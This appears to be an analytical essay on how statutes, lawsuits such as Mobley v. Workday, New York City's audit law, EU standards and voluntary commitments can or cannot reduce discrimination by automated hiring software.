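The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer to tell a job applicant that it uses software in hiring decisions. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played, and it must name the product and its developer if she asks. She can then correct factual errors in her file, but not the score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the decision and doesn't default to the software's output.

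An employer owes her that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one that has rejected 1,520 people may say that reviewing them all would not be commercially reasonable. The University of Washington experiment suggests that the reviewer may also be less independent than the Act assumes. The applicant learns only about her own case, and nobody has to calculate the ratio of 0.6, which she would need to show that the screener disadvantages group B.

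Only the attorney general can enforce these new duties. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Act also excludes advertising, so it would not cover a platform that shows lumber jobs mostly to men.

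The Act strengthens claims under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law. Both developers and deployers can be liable for a discriminatory decision that such a tool materially influenced, and the Act divides fault between them. A developer is liable only if the employer used the product as the developer intended or agreed. The Act also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other, although both can still buy insurance. A large developer therefore can't use its bargaining power to make a small employer pay for the developer's discrimination. Neither company can use the software as a defence. Connecticut has had a similar rule since October, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

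### The European Union's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also manage risks to fundamental rights and design the product so that people can oversee it without trusting it too readily. An employer must assign competent people to that oversight and tell applicants it uses the system. The Act sets no maximum gap in outcomes, so a developer could meet these duties and still sell a product with a ratio of 0.6 between groups, if it could justify the gap under equality law.

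None of these duties applies to hiring or credit software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date. Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe has to rely mainly on older law, such as the ban on indirect discrimination.

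According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis on which companies can process personal data to detect bias. European data protection law normally restricts the use of ethnicity data, which an engineer may need to calculate an impact ratio.

### What Mobley v. Workday can do that publicity can't

Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability at the many employers where he applied. He received rejections within minutes or hours, some overnight, according to JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*. He argues that their speed and timing point to automated screening.

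Workday answered that only employers make hiring decisions. Mobley argues that Workday can be liable as an "agent" acting on the employers' behalf. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court let his claims proceed in July 2024, after the EEOC had filed a brief supporting him. In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are liable too. Because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California, applicants who live elsewhere may also be able to use the law. Bad publicity about one employer would not have affected Workday, whose name most applicants never see.

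A lawsuit can also compel evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Airbnb could shut down researchers' test accounts, but a judge can punish a defendant that refuses to hand over evidence. Courts often keep commercial material confidential, so the public doesn't see everything a company hands over, but the filings in the Workday case already give some detail. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features in dispute. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

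Finally, a lawsuit offers compensation, and a group lawsuit offers it to people who couldn't afford to sue alone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. She reasoned that common evidence could establish whether the system disadvantages them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reports. She also refused to let the company appeal that point mid-case, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department's June opinion concerns Title VII, so it doesn't directly threaten the age claim.

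More than 15,000 people have joined that claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group and to reject wider classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. According to Mills, the hearing on the age group is on 9 March 2027. If the court breaks up the group, each person would have to sue alone, and most would probably give up.

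Workday has a reasonable argument that more than 11,500 customers with different settings don't amount to one hiring practice. But if courts accept that argument too readily, a vendor could avoid group lawsuits just by making its product configurable. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and the applicants have won no compensation.

### The case against relying on statute

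Mobley's lawsuit will be about four years old at the March hearing, which concerns only who may sue together. Colorado passed a duty of care in 2024 and repealed it before anyone had to comply. The EU passed its AI Act the same year and won't apply it to hiring software until the end of 2027. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so a law written to describe today's products may not cover later ones.

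Discrimination law also fits algorithms poorly. An applicant has to identify the practice that caused the gap, but a decision may combine two vendors' models, an employer's settings and a recruiter's judgement. The proposed classes in Mobley's case cover six years of applications, and by the time a court finds a fault, the software may no longer be in use. The law can even block a remedy, since American lending law forbids a lender to use gender to correct a model that overcharges women.

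Statutes are politically reversible too. The federal government abandoned disparate impact without amending Title VII, and a later administration could revive it just as quickly. An employer that buys a screening tool to use for ten years can't tell which interpretation will apply when someone sues.

A government can stop enforcing a statute much more easily than it can repeal one, so the charge of reversibility is only partly right. Google, by comparison, rewrote its AI principles without needing anyone's vote. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 and abandoned his legal theory the next year, but his case continued because the statute lets individuals sue. A right that individuals can enforce is therefore more durable than one that depends on an official. The main weakness of Colorado's new duties is that an attorney general who loses interest can leave them unenforced.

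### Why voluntary measures fail where discrimination pays

Norms, publicity and standards reduce bias only if the firm, or somebody it depends on, wants less of it. Becker argued that competition makes prejudice expensive, but statistical discrimination can be profitable. When it is profitable, the firms that discriminate most have the least reason to stop voluntarily, and a firm that stops may lose business to one that doesn't. A statute that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage.

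The earlier example of an employer that could test applicants from group B shows what a statute has to achieve. When each test cost 3, the employer made 8 on a hire from group B and 10 on a hire from group A. Suppose those figures are thousands of dollars and the employer hires 100 people a year. Ignoring group B then earns it an extra

100 × $2,000 = $200,000 a year.

If discrimination carries a 1% annual chance of a $2 million judgment, the expected cost is $20,000, and the employer will keep ignoring group B. Obeying the law pays better only if the chance exceeds 10%. A voluntary code with no penalty adds nothing to this calculation unless managers care about it. But a statute that nobody enforces adds very little either, so the EEOC's withdrawal matters even though the right to sue remains.

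Mortgage lenders rejected fewer Black applicants after discrimination settlements, which is some evidence that enforcement works, though it doesn't prove that the settlements were the cause. American lenders also have to report applicants' race and the outcome of each application, so officials and researchers can look for racial gaps. Hiring software has no comparable public record, apart from what a few rules such as New York City's audit law require, and a statute against discrimination is likely to achieve less where nobody can see the selection rates.

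## How law strengthens or weakens the other levers

A statute can affect the other levers even when it doesn't forbid discrimination. It can inform the market, for instance by making employers publish their résumé screener's impact ratio so that customers can compare screeners. It can give a private standard legal weight, so that a developer that follows the standard has less to prove. The threat of liability can push a firm to act before a court orders it to, which may be why Meta extended the ad system from its housing settlement to job and credit ads. But law can also weaken the other levers if firms respond with paperwork instead of fairer decisions.

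### What New York City makes employers publish

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, regulates "automated employment decision tools" through audits and disclosure. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates that it will do so and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another process, but the employer needn't offer one unless some other law requires it.

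The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the screener. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law's reasoning that applicants who can read the audits will make informed choices about where to apply, which would give employers and vendors a reason to use fairer models.

Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives the screener's score and years of experience a weight of 50% each, and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions, needs no audit because neither criterion outweighs the other. Raising the score's weight to 51% would trigger the audit requirement, although the same applicants would probably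 advance.

### Few employers posted an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such tools, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition or put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most companies in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

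A longer search found more audits, but still not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 116 audits from 31 organisations by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software scores people.

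### What the published ratios leave out

The two studies report different results for the audited tools largely because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits, each of which contains many ratios, had at least one below 0.8. If an audit reports 25 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%. Real ratios in the same audit aren't independent, but the example shows that the two findings can both be true.

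Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the employer or vendor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

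Suppose an audit reports that a tool advanced 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 270 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.9, and leaves out 500 people of unknown group. If all 500 belonged to group B, its rate could be as low as 270 ÷ 1,500 = 18% if none of them advanced, a ratio of 0.6, or as high as 770 ÷ 1,500 = 51% if all of them did, a ratio of 1.7. By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

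The prescribed measure can also fail to show a gap. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group score above the median. The published ratio is then 1.0. But if group A's scores are more spread out, the 480 highest scorers could include 300 people from group A and 180 from group B. An employer that interviews those 480 would select applicants from group B at 0.6 times the rate for group A.

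Some audits provide little information about real applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of actual hiring records, and one auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company can post an audit that covers few of its own decisions.

Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors about their work under the law. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors described trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law was vague enough to allow cherry-picking. One said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily choose records that made a tool look excellent. Another auditor's client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is female. The law binds employers but not vendors, so auditors sometimes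 had to pressure a vendor to release the data.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for enforcement. She said it had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, let alone whether the score carried enough weight in the decision for the law to apply.

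In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, which included better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

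The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) adds that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) says that the department has issued its first fines under Local Law 144, but names no employer and gives no amounts, so the claim needs confirmation. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

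### Did disclosure change a tool or a purchase?

None of these studies traces a fairer hiring tool, or an employer's change of vendor, to a published audit. The best attempt to find a trend was limited by incomplete records. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 had a follow-up in 2024. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, and most audits don't identify the version of the tool, so a better ratio might reflect different applicants or a different product.

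New York City's law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require them to be audited.

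A few auditors saw smaller benefits inside companies. One said the work had made clients think about responsible AI and given their staff a shared document to discuss. This is a change in norms more than in markets, and it might lead to better tools later.

Disclosure has worked better where people could use it. In the late 1990s Los Angeles County made restaurants display a single letter grade for hygiene in the window, where diners could see it before choosing where to eat. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades, though later researchers disputed their finding that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. By contrast, the Cornell students often couldn't find an audit in half an hour, and an applicant who found one would face a table of ratios with little explanation.

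Employers choosing software could make better use of the audit information, but the city keeps no central collection where they could compare vendors. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating one, along with a standard format and a rule against overwriting old audits. These changes would be cheap, and without them the law hasn't fairly tested whether market pressure can reduce bias.

### Standards that carry a legal presumption

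The EU's AI Act uses law to strengthen private standards. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

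If the screener's developer has to show that it examined its training data properly for bias, a harmonised standard lets it show that it followed the prescribed steps instead of having to defend its own method. A regulator that still objects has to explain why those steps weren't enough. The developer would normally make the first assessment itself, since the Act doesn't require an outside certifier for hiring software.

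The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act. A rejected applicant could still sue under the older ban on indirect discrimination, and the developer's conformity with the Act wouldn't settle whether the gap in outcomes between groups was justified. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that vendors advertise, doesn't create the presumption because the EU has not made it a harmonised standard.

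In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, and they missed the date. In October 2025 they shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, and opened a draft on quality management to public comment. The standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, has also been in draft. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for hiring software to December 2027. If the standards still aren't ready, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of compliance as the standards would.

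Once a private document has legal force, the public has a stronger claim to read it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have given two campaign groups access to harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards are part of EU law. A charity that represents rejected applicants could use the same argument to see what a bias standard requires.

Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, argues that neither the AI Act nor its opposite, an American proposal to suspend state regulation of AI, achieves its aims on discrimination. He prefers adding a few narrow procedural duties, such as thorough documentation, to existing laws. The danger is that courts may come to treat the procedure as the goal.

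### When a company's own procedures define fairness

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman of the Airbnb experiment) spent decades studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. She argued that because Title VII forbids discrimination without specifying what an employer must do to avoid it, personnel managers and lawyers fill the gap with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and training. These spread from firm to firm until every responsible employer seems to have them. Employees and their lawyers then come to see them as signs of fair treatment, and eventually judges do too, often without asking whether they work. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations a law regulates help to determine what it means.

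In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned an employer's procedures, judges who treated the procedures as relevant, and judges who inferred fair treatment from the procedures' existence without examining whether they were adequate. This last kind of deference became more common over time and was more likely when the plaintiff had little power. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave such procedures more weight when it let employers defend some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the chance to complain.

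The evidence is limited because most disputes never produce a judicial opinion, and some of the growing deference may reflect procedures that had improved. But the study shows that judges often relied on a procedure's existence to draw conclusions that only its results could support.

AI audits could follow the same path. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit of a hiring tool that used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. If employers keep presenting such audits in court, judges may start to see an annual audit as what a fair employer does. California's new law on AI verifiers already makes some audits relevant but not conclusive evidence. The screener's developer could then defend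 a ratio of 0.6 with an audit report, an ethics policy and a management certificate, though none of them changed any decisions.

Some procedures do change outcomes. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Making particular people or committees responsible for progress did the most to bring more women and Black men into management, while training and evaluating managers did the least. For the screener, this suggests that making a named manager responsible for raising the ratio would work better than a policy telling everyone to be fair.

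### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a more hopeful account of self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They imagined enforcement as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the broad base. Regulators start there because these methods are cheap and suit firms that want to comply. If a firm doesn't cooperate, regulators move up to warnings, then fines, and finally penalties that could close the business. They move back down when the firm reforms. Because everyone knows regulators can impose the harshest penalties, they rarely have to.

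On this account, Mayuga's education-first approach was a reasonable place to start, but her department had no credible next step. It found a problem in only one of 32 audits, so an employer that ignored its advice had little to fear. Levine's department looks more like the pyramid, if it can find employers that have wrongly decided the law doesn't cover them.

More enforcement would fix only part of the problem. Local Law 144 penalises an employer for a missing audit or notice, but not for a bad impact ratio, so even at the top of the enforcement pyramid the department can only require audits and notices. To answer Edelman's objection, regulators would have to apply their heaviest penalties to unjustified gaps that a firm knows about and leaves in place.

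Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. The screener's developer might propose to test every release and withhold any with a ratio below 0.8 unless it could justify the gap. It could choose the method but couldn't drop the rule when a deadline approached. A friendly regulator might approve weak rules, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and the power to act on it. Local Law 144 has no such arrangement, and according to Wright and colleagues it gives job seekers no right to sue over a missing audit.

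### Enforcing a voluntary promise

Existing law can make a voluntary commitment enforceable without a new statute. The legal scholar Duha Ali argues this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026). International principles on AI ethics and consumer protection are soft law, so they can't by themselves be enforced against a private company. According to Ali, courts can already enforce some of what these principles call for through anti-discrimination statutes, and she looks to contracts, tort law, directors' duties and certification for the rest.

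Contract law is the most direct way to make a voluntary pledge enforceable. If the developer of a screening tool publicly pledges to treat all groups fairly, a customer can have a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates written into the sales agreement, then claim its money back if the tool falls short. Applicants usually couldn't enforce the agreement, because they didn't sign it and it probably wasn't written to give them rights.

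Consumer protection law can apply to promises that a company makes only in its advertising. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software, of falsely claiming that its product had no racial or gender bias. The company agreed to an order that forbids such misrepresentations. The agency had to show only that the company had made a claim it couldn't support, not that the software discriminated. A firm can avoid this kind of case by saying nothing about fairness, so the threat of enforcement improves the honesty of advertising more reliably than it improves products.

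Regulators can also act against unfair conduct when a company has made no promise. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) identified 15 American legal actions over algorithmic discrimination, including both consumer protection cases and civil rights claims. In one of the consumer protection cases, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that these errors were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian people. Rite Aid settled in 2023 and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

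Job applicants may also have a claim under consumer law. According to Mills, the plaintiffs in a class action filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, a hiring software company, argue that the company's scored profiles of applicants are consumer reports, like credit files. If the court agrees, applicants would gain the right to be notified and to dispute what the profiles contain, whether or not the scores discriminate.

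Tort law is less certain, and Ali calls the theory "emerging". An applicant could argue that the developer was negligent because it ignored a recognised standard for testing bias. But she would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial.

Company directors also have a duty, named after the 1996 Caremark case, to make a good-faith effort to oversee serious legal risks. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore obvious warnings of discrimination, but these suits rarely succeed, and any damages normally go to the company rather than the applicants. The duty might still lead a board to discuss the screener's ratio, though a board that only wants to protect itself may settle for a reassuring policy.

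### Does fear of liability stop firms from measuring?

An employer that calculates an impact ratio of 0.6 creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. Wright and colleagues argue that this risk gives employers a strong incentive towards "deliberate ignorance". Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a figure that might support a federal discrimination claim, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that comply.

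The incentive to withhold an audit is strongest for employers with the worst results. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and an employer that doesn't post one risks the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 saves money by posting if the chance of that fine is above 3.7%. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 might also expect posting to add a 5% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit, which raises the expected cost of posting by $100,000. It saves money by posting only if the chance of the fine is above 22%. If the actual chance is 10%, only the first employer saves money by posting, so the public sees only the good audit. Weak enforcement would therefore make tools with published audits look better than hiring tools in general.

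This motive is plausible, but nobody has measured how many employers act on it. Most employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said the law didn't cover them, and some may have sincerely believed it. Ignorance also gives employers limited protection. Once someone sues, her lawyers can demand the hiring records and calculate the selection rates themselves, and an employer that never tested the screener will struggle to show that it measures anything the job requires.

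The law can help firms keep bias-test results confidential. DLA Piper advertises bias testing under legal privilege and suggests the same protection for reviews of employers' existing audits. Ali's abstract also mentions a 2026 ruling that narrowed discovery of a vendor's own bias-testing data. This confidentiality can make firms more willing to test, but it keeps the results from the applicants who need them, and firms can still choose not to fix the bias they find.

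American lending law has a better compromise. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of certain voluntary self-tests confidential, but only if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people who pose as borrowers to a branch. It doesn't cover the lender's ordinary loan records, which officials and applicants can still analyse. A similar rule for hiring could protect the developer's experiments with the screener while still letting a court examine the employer's actual selection rates.

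That would remove one reason not to test, but an employer with a bad ratio could still choose not to measure it. A legislature could require every large employer to report selection rates by group to a regulator, whether software or a recruiter made the decisions. An employer could then no longer avoid scrutiny by giving the score a weight of 50%, and the regulator could immediately see who had failed to report.
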